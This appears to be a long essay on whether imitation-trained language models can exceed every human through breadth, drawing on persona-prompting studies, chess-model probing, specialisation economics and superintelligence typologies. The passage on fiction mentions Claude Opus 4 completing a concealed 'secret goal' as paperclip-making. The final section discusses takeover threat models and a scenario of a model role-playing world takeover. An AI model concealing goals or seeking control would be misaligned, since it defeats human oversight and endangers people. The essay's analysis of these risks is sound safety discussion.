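These attempts become useful when they can be checked. Suppose one proposed connection in a thousand is real. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject the other 999 attempted proofs with little effort. In medicine, a cell experiment that wrongly passes 5% of useless compounds would leave about 50 false leads alongside the real one, and only years of trials could separate them. Models may therefore be just as good at proposing connections in medicine as in mathematics, yet produce far fewer confirmed discoveries there.

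A model whose confidence matched the quality of its ideas could reduce this problem. On BrainBench, the models were right more often when the difference in perplexity between the two abstracts was larger. But in *SciPredict*, where models had to produce the answer, they were right about 20% of the time whatever confidence they stated. The human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. An expert with a similar overall score to a model would be much more useful for deciding which experiments to run.

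None of these explanations replaces breadth entirely. A search can only try number fields if the model knows about them, and a proof checker can only accept a proof that something has proposed. We still don't know how much breadth contributes. One could find out by training two models that differ only in whether their text includes algebraic number theory, then giving both the same reinforcement learning, time and geometric problems. Luo, Sun and Love's plan to add psychology to a neuroscience model is a small version of this experiment.

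## How much of what a model knows can one character use?

A model that has learned both number theory and geometry can still write a character who knows neither. A base model learns to continue each text as its author would, which includes leaving out whatever the author didn't know. It could therefore learn what all the authors in its training data knew and still never write a character who knows more than a single author did.

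Suppose a model has to predict the answer to a chemistry question on a web page. School pupils get such questions right 20% of the time and chemists 95%. If the style of the page suggests a 90% chance that a pupil is writing, a good predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 27.5%. In general,

P(answer) = Σ P(writer) · P(answer | writer)

where the sum runs over kinds of writer, and P(writer) is the model's estimate, from the text so far, of who is writing. Adding "I have taught chemistry for thirty years" to the page might raise the figure to nearly 95%, though the network has learned no chemistry in the meantime.

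A character's mistakes are weak evidence about what knowledge the model has. If other prompts reliably produce the right answer, the model has knowledge that the character lacks.

### One store of knowledge or many?

Participants in an online discussion of models that imitate many people proposed several ways such a network might be organised. They called the proposals speculative and expected each to be wrong in detail.

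At one extreme, the network contains a separate imitation of each kind of writer and uses the prompt to pick one. In a less extreme version, the network estimates what kind of person is writing and switches abilities on or off accordingly. At the other extreme, the network has a single store of knowledge and ability, larger than any person's, and applies limits to each character. It might learn those limits as a list or work out what a given writer would know, as a novelist does.

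| Hypothesis | Effect of prompting | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate imitations | An unfamiliar mixture of traits produces an ordinary person somewhere in between | Produces a slightly different person |
| Abilities divided by type of writer | Each prompt reaches some knowledge and shuts off the rest | Struggles to give one character all of it |
| One store with learned limits | Prompts unlike the training text may escape the limits | Can lift the limits quickly |
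| One store, with reasoning about what the writer knows | Can produce a believable expert in any combination of fields | Can produce a character who knows everything the network does |

The hypotheses' predictions differ most for characters who combine fields. The hydrologist gets 90% of lake questions and 30% of beetle questions right, and the entomologist has the opposite scores. If a question requires one fact from each field, each specialist will know both facts about 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3). The same is true of a model that has to answer as one or the other. A character with both specialists' knowledge would know both facts 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Asking for an expert on lakes and beetles should therefore help a great deal if there is one store of knowledge, and very little if knowledge is divided.

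One participant argued that some version of the single store has to be true, at least for facts. A large model has memorised more of Wikipedia than any person has, and it knows more programming languages. Each prompt may limit the imitation, but different prompts can together draw out more than any person knows. To deny that a model could ever use the whole store, you would have to claim that no prompt or further training could reach all of it, and that the parts you can reach always happen to match what some person knows. The participant thought this claim was remarkable and would need strong evidence.

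The reply was that a sceptic can make a much weaker claim. For each fact there might be a prompt that elicits it, but no single prompt that elicits them all. For example, certain knowledge might come out only when the prompt reads as though an American gun-rights activist wrote it.

These positions are compatible. Someone with a list of unrelated questions could use a different prompt for each and benefit from the whole pool. But to exceed every author, a single character has to draw on many fields from one prompt, so the reply raises the more relevant doubt.

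### Telling a model who it is

The simplest test is a role prompt, such as "You are an expert in biology". *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) reports that models did better when playing an expert in the subject of the question than an expert in another subject. We would expect this if a model's knowledge were divided among its characters, but the comparison doesn't show whether the right role helps or the wrong one hurts.

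Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared models given a role with models given none. Across four families of models and 2,410 factual questions, adding a role did not improve performance overall, and the effect of any particular role was largely random.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The models played roles that varied step by step in education, for example from uneducated to graduate level, or in specialization, for example from an expert in history to one in ancient history to one in Minoan civilization. On average, each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, each step in specialization by 0.8, and each step towards the question's own field by only 0.2. In most cases, models did about equally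 well playing an expert in the right field, a related field or an unrelated field.

Irrelevant details could matter far more. Giving a model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. The researchers took the worst result from a set of names or colours, so the typical loss is smaller.

Expert roles can make answers worse. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model without a role correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. In the role of a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes that add up to less than 3, when there is only one. Expert roles did improve the format and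 tone of answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

The effects of role prompts in these studies are mostly small, and differences in expertise don't explain the largest ones. If each role gave the model access to only one store of knowledge, we would expect large, predictable effects, and a model playing a legal expert would be bad at algebra.

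Researchers can also look for limits by asking a model to show less ability. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) told models to answer school mathematics questions as a weak student who makes realistic mistakes. In a further test, they also told the models to check whether their answer suited such a student and revise it.

| Model | No role | Weak student | Weak student, after revision |
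|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

OpenAI's o1 wrote noticeably different reasoning when playing weak and strong students, but it reached the right answer equally often in both roles. Claude could play a very weak student, but mostly after reviewing its first attempt. These models seem to give a character their own ability by default and have to add any ignorance.

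But all of these models had gone through post-training, which rewards right answers, so they may have lost a base model's tendency to limit each character to its author's level of knowledge. Testing for that tendency requires a model trained only to predict text.

### Raising a chess model's strength from inside

Karvonen (2024) studied such a model in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. Like the chess models in *Transcendence*, it learned from written records of Lichess games, without seeing the players' ratings. Karvonen trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. The model had evidently learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps it predict their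 moves.

To test whether this estimate affects how the model plays, Karvonen averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one. Adding this difference to the network's activity during play should raise its estimate of the players' skill, and subtracting it should lower the estimate. The table shows the model's win rate over 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win.

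| Start of the game | No change | Players made to seem stronger | Players made to seem weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Position after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

A game that opens with 20 random moves looks like the work of terrible players. The probe classed 99.4% of these games as weak, and the model then played them badly. Making the players seem stronger recovered much of the lost strength without any training. So the model could play these positions better than it did, but it played badly because it was predicting the moves of players who seemed weak.

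This counts against the idea that unusual prompts let a character exceed its limits. Random positions are about as unlike ordinary games as legal chess can be, yet the model responded to them by predicting the moves of weak players. Similarly, a user who writes a strange prompt hoping for a superhuman answer might get one typical of people who write strange things.

The results also rule out separate imitations in the most literal sense, because strong players hardly ever face such positions and the model had no examples to copy. The model's abilities could still be divided, since the added difference might switch the network from one way of playing to another. Chess results also can't show whether a character can use several fields at once, such as law and chemistry, because playing strength is a single scale.

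### What a model can tell about a writer

The chess model can estimate players' ratings, an ability the players themselves never displayed in the game records. Language models similarly learn from ordinary text to infer who is writing, because this helps them predict what comes next.

*Beyond Memorization* (2023) showed that language models could infer writers' personal attributes from their posts on forums and social networks. The models could still infer many of these attributes, including age and location, after anonymization software had processed the text. People also guess such things about each other, but they rarely write the guesses down.

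*SoK* (2023), a review of what models memorise, suggests the skill could come from the many texts that appear alongside facts about their author, such as newspaper columns with biographical details. The review also cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a model trained on text with grammatical errors made errors of its own when responding to prompts that contained errors, which required it to detect how well the writer wrote.

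This is easier to show for age than for identity. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) asked base models who wrote literary excerpts. A model could answer correctly by recognising the author's style or by remembering the passage. The researchers assumed that these models had no profile of each author's style, so they treated frequent correct answers as a sign of memory.

An estimate inside the network is useful to a character only if the character can state it. The chess model's estimate of a player's rating affects every game, but the model writes only moves, so nobody can ask for the estimate. Karvonen needed a probe to read it. Chatbots can state their guesses, as they did in *Beyond Memorization*. But an assistant's stated guess about a user's age may not match the estimate that shapes its replies. One could check by asking the assistant for its guess and reading the network with a probe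 in the same conversation.

Post-training can affect what a model is able to report. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are generating a text themselves, while base models cannot. It also cites earlier work in which some post-trained models, but not base models, could pick out their own writing later. It interprets this as the model recognising the assistant character.

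### What a little training can change

A few examples can't teach a model much chemistry, but they could teach it which character to write. If brief fine-tuning greatly improves a model's answers, it has probably brought out knowledge the model already had.

Marks and colleagues describe a common view among developers that post-training draws out abilities a base model already has. A base model can write good code but often doesn't, because good code isn't always the likeliest continuation. In the strongest version of the view, every training example acts as evidence about who is writing. Suppose a model initially assigns a 20% probability to the writer being a careful programmer, and a careful programmer is three times as likely as a careless one to produce each example of clean code. Five examples multiply the odds by 3⁵, from 1:4 to 243:4, which raises the probability to about 98%. The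 model then writes much better code, even though the examples haven't taught it any programming.

Training a model on descriptions of a behavior can have the same effect as training it on examples. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no German replies.

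Training can also take knowledge away from a character. Another model, after being trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. That training included nothing about the number of states, but the old names made the model more likely to write as someone from the nineteenth century, who wouldn't know about the other twelve. The network presumably still contained the right number, but this character couldn't use it.

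The bird-name result fits divided knowledge and a single store with limits equally well. In both cases, training on one habit changes the model's estimate of the writer, which determines what the character knows. But if knowledge is divided, fine-tuning can only exchange one human-sized set of abilities for another.

It is also unclear how much of post-training works this way, and Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, which suggests that training mostly draws on existing abilities. Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to acquire a new ability when trained on difficult chess puzzles. In Karan and Du's mathematics experiment, a better way of sampling from a base model achieved most of what reinforcement learning did, which supports the view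 that training mostly draws on existing abilities. Marks and colleagues think that treating all fine-tuning as evidence about the writer goes too far.

### Could a model write someone wiser than any real person?

Evidence about the writer can only make some characters more likely than others. If a model can't represent anyone wiser than the authors it learned from, no number of examples will make it produce such a character.

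In a 2023 interview, Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that next-token prediction might only match human performance. Sutskever answered that if the network is smart enough, you can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, and it might be able to extrapolate the answer even if no such person exists.

Patel asked where the model would get such insight. Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of ordinary people. To predict them well, a model has to learn how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to what they do. It could then predict how someone with a new combination of characteristics would act, including someone with far greater mental ability than the rest of us. He expected this to work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely.

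People also write about imaginary geniuses, and a model might imitate those instead of real ones. A novelist can make a detective look brilliant by choosing the murderer before writing the clues. A model learns from such stories how to sound brilliant, but that isn't enough to solve a user's real problem, because nobody has chosen the answer in advance.

Models do borrow from fiction in this way. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and left the goal blank. Claude filled in "making paperclips". Its training probably didn't encourage that goal, but it is a standard example in stories and discussions of dangerous AI. A model asked to write a being of superhuman wisdom could draw on the same kind of source.

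Predicting how well a wiser person would do is also easier than predicting what they would say. Suppose doctors with 5, 10 and 20 years of experience make the right diagnosis 60%, 70% and 75% of the time. A model could extrapolate that a doctor with 40 years of experience would be right a little under 80% of the time. But to write that doctor's diagnosis of a particular patient, the model has to work out what is wrong with the patient. A prompt can remove a limit on the character but can't give the network an ability it lacks. Sutskever's argument therefore depends mostly on his condition that the network be smart enough.

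Karvonen's chess model is a small-scale example. In games from the standard position, making the players seem stronger to the model raised its win rate by less than 3 percentage points. When Karvonen pushed this change too far, the model produced illegal moves and random characters. Its training games had an average rating of 1690, above the model's own level, so it had little unused skill. A more capable network might have more, but making the players seem stronger did not make this one play like a grandmaster.

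Sutskever's suggestion is more plausible for a character who combines abilities that different people have. A hydrologist who is also an entomologist doesn't need insights that no human has ever had. The network only has to combine what it learned from two groups of authors in one character.

### The assistant as a character that spans fields

Developers already train one character to use knowledge from many fields. In post-training, the same assistant gets questions about tax law, knitting and organic chemistry, and training makes good answers more likely whatever the subject. An assistant that answered like a tax lawyer and claimed to know nothing about knitting would score worse than one that could help with both, whether or not any one person could have known both.

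*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view in which post-training makes the assistant from fragments of many speakers, so its character doesn't come from any one of them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied which characters the assistant most resembles. They had three open models play 275 roles, including consultants, jesters and ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the network's internal activity for each role, then compared these averages with the default assistant's activity.

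"Generalist" was among the five roles closest to the default assistant in all three models, and "interpreter" and "synthesizer" were each among the closest in two. Roles differed most along a direction running from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards, to evaluators, analysts and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues found the same direction in base models, where it mainly promotes helpful people such as consultants and coaches, so post-training seems to build on characters already in the base model.

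If training rewards breadth, you would expect the assistant to resemble generalists internally. But a human generalist usually knows less about each subject than a specialist does, and the internal resemblance can't show whether the assistant has the same weakness. The GPQA results are better evidence. A single assistant outscored specialists on questions from three sciences, so post-training evidently doesn't limit it to what one person would know.

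The assistant's breadth may also explain why role prompts do so little. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, broke the internal activity of a small Gemma model down into features, recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They compared the default assistant with four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. Strengthening certain features made any speaker behave more like the assistant, for example by repeatedly offering help. In the middle and late layers, these features were active in the default assistant and, more weakly, in the assigned roles, but not in the stories.

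On this evidence, an assistant told to be a legal expert is still the assistant playing a lawyer, and it can still use what it knows about algebra. However, the later layers contained only seven such features, and the researchers studied replies to emotional messages without testing knowledge. Their result suggests that asking a character inside a story the same factual questions would be a better experiment than the usual role prompt, because any limits on knowledge that survive post-training should show up there.

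The separation isn't complete. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that an assistant fine-tuned on stories about human characters can take on those characters' traits and behaviour. It might also take on the limits of a character's knowledge, as the model with the archaic bird names did.

The assistant may also remain partly divided by type of writer. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured the direction that separates the assistant from other roles in Qwen3-32B, in 31 languages. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The English direction had a similarity of 0.911 to the Spanish one but only 0.378 to the Swahili one. Two separate measurements of the Swahili direction had a similarity of 0.886, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap. In general,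 languages with less web text had assistant directions less similar to the English one.

Speakers of different languages may therefore be talking to somewhat different characters. The measurement doesn't show whether those characters can use different amounts of the model's knowledge, but asking each character the same factual questions would.

An assistant could also span many fields without being one character. Marks and colleagues consider whether post-training teaches a model to switch between characters according to what the situation rewards. Hu and colleagues built a simple system like this, in which a gate activates expert behaviour only for requests where it helps. The system improved style and safety without reducing the model's accuracy on factual questions.

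A model that switched between specialists could answer every ordinary question as the right expert, and users might never notice the switch. It would have more trouble with a problem that nobody had identified as needing two fields, because neither specialist would know the other had something to add.

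## Can breadth alone make a character more capable than any human?

Suppose that an assistant can use everything its model learned from its authors, but in each single field it is no better than a competent human professional. It might still be more capable than any person, according to this argument:

1. The character is competent in every field.
2. No human is competent in every field.
3. Some tasks need several fields at once.
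4. Therefore, on those tasks, the character exceeds every human.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a task may need only two fields, and someone may well know both. The third premise has to be that some tasks need a combination of fields that no one person knows.

There are certainly combinations of fields that no one person has mastered. If we divide knowledge into 100 fields, there are 4,950 pairs, and there may be an expert somewhere for every useful pair. But there are about 75 million sets of five, and even if ten million people had each mastered a different set, they would cover only 13% of them. Most of these sets probably don't correspond to any task that anyone cares about, so the argument also depends on how many important problems require a combination that no one has mastered.

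### Three specialists and a generalist

Suppose a town wants to stop mosquitoes breeding in its reservoir by lowering the water at the right times. The plan needs hydrology, entomology and water law. It fails if any part is wrong, so its overall score is its lowest score in those fields. Each specialist scores 9 out of 10 in their own field and 2 in the others, while the character scores 7 in all three.

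| | Hydrology only | Entomology only | Law only | Hydrology and entomology | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Entomologist | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lawyer | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Character | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Specialists who coordinate perfectly | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The character loses 7 to 9 to the right specialist on every single-field task. On any task that needs two or more fields, it beats each specialist 7 to 2, but it never beats the specialists working as a team on either kind of task.

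Members of real teams, however, misunderstand each other. If a team loses one point for every pair of members, two specialists score 8 and still beat the character. Three specialists form three pairs, so they score 6 and lose to it. The more fields a task needs, the better a single mind does against a team, even if each team member knows more about their own field.

The result doesn't depend entirely on the lowest-score rule. If the overall score were the average of the three fields' scores, the hydrologist would get 4.3 on the reservoir plan and still lose. But if hydrology counted for more than 71% of the score, the hydrologist would win. Much professional work is probably like this, because one field matters a great deal and a rough idea of the others is enough.

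### Why people specialise

The economist Benjamin Jones attributes the limits of human breadth to the "burden of knowledge". Each generation inherits more knowledge than the last, so anyone who wants to add to it has to study for longer or learn a narrower part. Narrower specialists then have to work together. Jones found that, over time, US inventors were older at their first patent, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams.

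Research teams have also grown. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Expensive laboratories can't be the whole reason, because teamwork also grew in subjects that hardly use them. Over the same period, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57% in mathematics and from 17.5% to 51.5% in the social sciences. The main exception was the arts and humanities, where single authors still wrote over 90% of papers.

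Larger teams are only indirect evidence of narrower knowledge, because teams can grow for other reasons. Cheaper communication makes it easier to work with someone far away, and researchers in some fields may now list as authors people they would once have thanked in a footnote.

*Against the burden of knowledge*, an online essay, disputes that this burden explains why new ideas seem to take ever more research. It compares research to a car that burns more fuel without going faster, which could be because the car is climbing a hill, but also because the road is rough or the engine is worn out. Similarly, scientific institutions may be wasting the extra money and people. This is a reasonable objection to Jones's explanation of slowing progress, but the breadth argument depends only on the much safer claim that nobody can master everything.

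*The Scarcity Theory of Specialization* (George, 2026) argues that people specialise partly because memory and time are scarce, and that AI models show breadth and depth can grow together when these limits are relaxed. But George adds that specialisation also serves to coordinate people's work and certify who knows what. AI removes only the need to economise on memory and time. A town may still want a qualified engineer to approve a reservoir plan written by AI, however good the plan is.

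### What kind of superintelligence is this?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in a 2014 book. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for an online reading group, describes them roughly as follows:

| Kind | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Speed | What a human mind does, but much faster |
| Collective | What many smaller minds can do together, especially on tasks that split into parts |
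| Quality | Intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no better at the things they can do |

Breadth is closest to the collective kind. The character has the same advantage over the hydrologist as a group in which someone knows about insects. According to the summary, this advantage doesn't strictly require a group, because a single system could contain the same variety of knowledge and approaches. It would also avoid the overhead of communication between members.

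A group has other advantages that breadth doesn't provide. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, from AI Impacts, gives the example of a large accounting firm, which can do more work than one accountant. One character that knows every branch of accounting can't do this unless it is also fast or runs in many copies.

The character in the example also wouldn't count as a collective superintelligence. Bostrom's definition, given in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires a system to vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains, and the character can't outperform even three people who work well together.

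Writing the reservoir plan doesn't make the character a quality superintelligence, because a team of people can write it, even though no single person can. Breadth would give this kind of superintelligence only if having many fields in one mind produced ideas that no team could reach by talking. That could happen if a useful idea depends on connecting two facts that neither specialist would think to mention.

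Bostrom expects any of the three kinds could eventually produce the others. A broad character that is good at AI research, for instance, could help build a faster or deeper system, so its initial limits might not last.

### Depth and the results of 2026

Many hard problems need one person who knows a single subject extremely well. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether even humans are truly general and argue that AI should specialise rather than aim at generality. In the example, a system that scored 10 in hydrology and 0 in everything else would be more useful to a dam builder than the character that scored 7 in each subject.

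A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described how quickly research in a field can come to require deep expertise. The first paper reported fairly simple measurements and led to a Nobel Prize. Within years, a publishable experiment could involve stacking graphene and another material in precise layers, attaching wires in exact places and then destroying the surface underneath, while keeping everything smooth. General competence in physics, chemistry and engineering would not be enough to do this.

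Another commenter thought that organisation was the greater obstacle. By their count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. They suggested that this happened because only a limited number of papers in a field can get attention, however many its members write. If so, a character that had read every paper could be more valuable than another thousand specialists. The two explanations can both be partly true, and their relative importance probably differs from field to field.

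The breadth argument assumes that the character is no better than people in any one field. On that assumption, the depth objection holds for single-field tasks. By the end of 2026, the assumption was out of date in mathematics. AI systems had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, two problems that the best human researchers had failed to solve. Assistants also outscore specialists on science questions with known answers.

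These results strengthen the case that a character can exceed every human, but they don't support the argument from breadth, because a character that scores 10 in mathematics would beat the mathematicians without knowing any hydrology. If it scores 7 in hydrology, it also scores 7 on a problem that needs both fields, because the weaker field sets the limit. To beat the perfectly coordinated team, it would have to score above 9 in every field the task needs. Models aren't at that level in every field. When predicting the results of new experiments, even the best models did only slightly better than human experts.

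### Joining fields is a skill too

In the example, anyone who knows two fields can automatically use them together. But someone can know hydrology and entomology without noticing that a change in water level will strand the mosquito larvae. If joining fields is a skill of its own, that skill should also limit the score. A character that scores 7 in every field but 4 at joining them gets 4 on the reservoir plan. It still beats each specialist, but by much less.

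Combining fields is itself a skill, which raises a problem for the claim that no single skill is above human level. People do combine two fields, as a doctor trained in statistics may do every day, so a character with ordinary human skill at combining could handle a two-field task. But no human has ever known twenty professions and used them all on one problem, so there is no human level for the character to match. If we simply assume that it can do this, we have given it a superhuman skill and assumed the conclusion.

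One reply is that a character can combine many fields in a series of small steps. It could work out how the water level affects the larvae, then check whether the law allows that level, then estimate the cost. Each step needs only two fields, and people can manage such steps. Current models also work best this way, because they combine facts much more reliably when they write out the steps.

But errors accumulate with each step. If each join between two fields works 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a plan that links twenty fields through nineteen joins works only about 38% of the time. The character would have to check its own work well, or be allowed to test the plan and try again.

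The reply also assumes that the character knows which fields to combine. This is easy for the reservoir plan, because the problem already mentions water and mosquitoes. Swanson had no such clue when he linked Raynaud's syndrome to fish oil.

### People with libraries, colleagues and assistants

It is unfair to compare a model trained on text from every field with a person who isn't allowed to look anything up. A hydrologist who needs to know about mosquitoes can read about them or call an entomologist.

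Looking things up helps less than one might expect. On GPQA, scientists from other fields could search the web, but they seem to have known or found only about 12% of the answers without guessing, compared with 53% for the specialists. Someone who doesn't know a subject doesn't know what to look up and can't easily judge whether a source is relevant.

Teams evidently gain more from working together than they lose through misunderstandings. By 2000, team papers in science and engineering received 2.1 times as many citations as single-author papers, up from 1.7 times in 1955. They were also 6.3 times as likely to receive at least a thousand citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and teams can cite themselves more often, but in the fields examined, removing self-citations typically reduced the teams' advantage by only 5% to 10%.

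A person can also ask the character. If the hydrologist could use the character's knowledge perfectly, they would score 9 in hydrology and 7 in everything else, matching the character on the reservoir plan and beating it on hydrology alone. In practice, asking takes time, and the hydrologist may not realise there is a question to ask. So the claim that the character exceeds every human is most plausible for people working alone, weaker for a person with a good library, and weakest for a person with good colleagues or with the character itself.

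### A snapshot of what people know

People can also keep learning. Suppose the hydrologist starts to study entomology and gains one point a year. After five years, the hydrologist equals the character on tasks that need both fields, and after six is ahead. Adding law at the same rate would take another six years. So if the character can't also learn, its lead over any one person is temporary, although that person would need several lifetimes to catch up in every field.

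Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that imitation can't teach a language model to learn continually. A model may be good at imitating a typical person, Joe, both as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But Byrnes thinks it can't imitate the process that changes Joe during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a new field.

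This is because learning changes Joe's brain, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Byrnes imagines a language-model-style network trained to imitate another program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout by adjusting its own parameters over a million steps. The imitator can learn to play as the program does at some stage of the program's training. But to continue improving as the program does, the imitator would have to reproduce the effects of all those adjustments without changing its own parameters.

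Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, find the learning algorithm it was imitating, and run it. Real networks can't search so widely, and he thinks the only practical way to get the results of a long learning process is to run that process.

Byrnes proposes a test for language models. Developers would remove all linear algebra, and everything derived from it, from a model's training text, then give the finished model several textbooks on the subject and ask it to solve tricky problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because the ideas in linear algebra depend on each other. For example, a student has to know what a matrix is to understand eigenvectors, which are directions that a matrix stretches without turning. The student can master these ideas one at a time, but the model has to work through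 all of them again, within its fixed number of layers, every time it produces a token.

A commenter objected that the model could write notes. It might work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and use it to understand the next idea. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for notes that helped. Byrnes answered that such notes are only a longer textbook, which the model again has to understand from scratch. The commenter agreed that models at the time would fail the test, which nobody had run, but thought that later ones might pass.

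Another commenter pointed to a technique from the company Sakana AI that quickly turns a document into a small update to a model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't consider this real continual learning, which should let new ideas build on earlier ones without limit. But the technique suggests that a developer could combine imitation with some other way of learning. Byrnes expects someone to invent such a method eventually. He also says the argument doesn't show that language models are stupid or can't lead to superintelligence.

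The objection weakens the breadth argument most when a task requires new concepts. The character doesn't have to imitate an entomologist's years at university, because it has already learned from what entomologists wrote afterwards. Byrnes similarly argues that someone who had read two billion lines of code could, without learning anything new, recombine what they knew to complete a programming task that takes a professional eight hours. A snapshot of millions of experts could do many tasks in the same way. It would fall behind when the experts moved on, at least until a developer trained a new model on what they had written since.

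### A library or a thinker?

Some researchers think models should not be compared with individual people at all. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology" that, like writing or libraries, passes on what people already know. The political scientist Henry Farrell takes up this view in *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* and describes AI as a new way to organise and coordinate human intelligence. He argues that the chess models that outplayed the players they learned from are evidence of this, because they pooled those players' choices rather than reasoning about the game.

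On this view, the character doesn't exceed humans any more than a library does. A library contains more knowledge than any of its readers, but nobody calls it more capable than them. One of the essay's commenters also worried that a system that reports the consensus would make a wrong consensus harder to escape.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik tested whether language models could do more than pass on knowledge. Their experiment, published in 2023, is described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*. They gave 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models descriptions of everyday objects. One task was to say which objects go together, such as a compass and a ruler, and the other was to solve a problem without the usual tool. For example, the best choice for drawing a circle without a compass was a teapot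 with a round bottom, not a ruler or a stove.

| | Objects that go together | New use for an object |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 84% | 95% |
| Language models | 59% to 83% | 8% to 75% |

The best model was about as good as people at matching objects but worse than the children at finding new uses. The models tested are now more than three years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Yiu's conclusion at the time, that AI can transmit known information but is "not an innovator", is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026. The proofs draw on published ideas, but no mathematician had combined those ideas to solve the problems.

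A weaker version of Farrell's view is still defensible. The systems that found the proofs were trained with reinforcement learning and could search for a long time, so a model trained only to imitate might still be more like a library. The view also explains the character's breadth, which comes from the work of millions of people. But neither point changes the scores in the example. If a town could get a better reservoir plan from a talking library than from any single expert, the library would be more capable at that task, whether or not it thinks.

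### Would a broad imitator still be safe?

Whether imitators can exceed humans also matters for AI risk. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a model trained to imitate people would be very unlikely to seize control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would cause or allow extinction if they did. A model that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, which an advanced imitator should not be.

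This argument relies on facts about what people can do and what they want, and breadth affects only what a character can do. Suppose that seizing control required a score of at least 5 in each of ten fields. No specialist in the example could do it, but a character that scored 7 in every field could. The fact that no human has ever seized control would then be poor evidence about whether the character could.

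Governments and large companies already employ experts in every relevant field, and none has gained control over all of humanity. They have rivals with the same breadth. A character with broad knowledge would face those rivals too, so breadth would probably not be enough to gain control without another advantage, such as speed, depth or a very large number of copies.

What people want is more reassuring. Knowing both chemistry and law doesn't make a person want everyone dead, and there is no obvious reason it would make a character want that. Still, a model can write characters with much worse motives than most of the authors it learned from.

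Cohen and Hutter reply to a scenario by Gwern Branwen in which a model comes to treat its own recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over the world. They think a model would be unlikely to make this mistake unless someone set it up deliberately. Even then, they argue, the model would be imitating a human author, and no human author knows how to take over the world. The author would describe the villain's strategy in general terms, so nothing much would happen if someone connected the villain's actions to the internet as the author typed.

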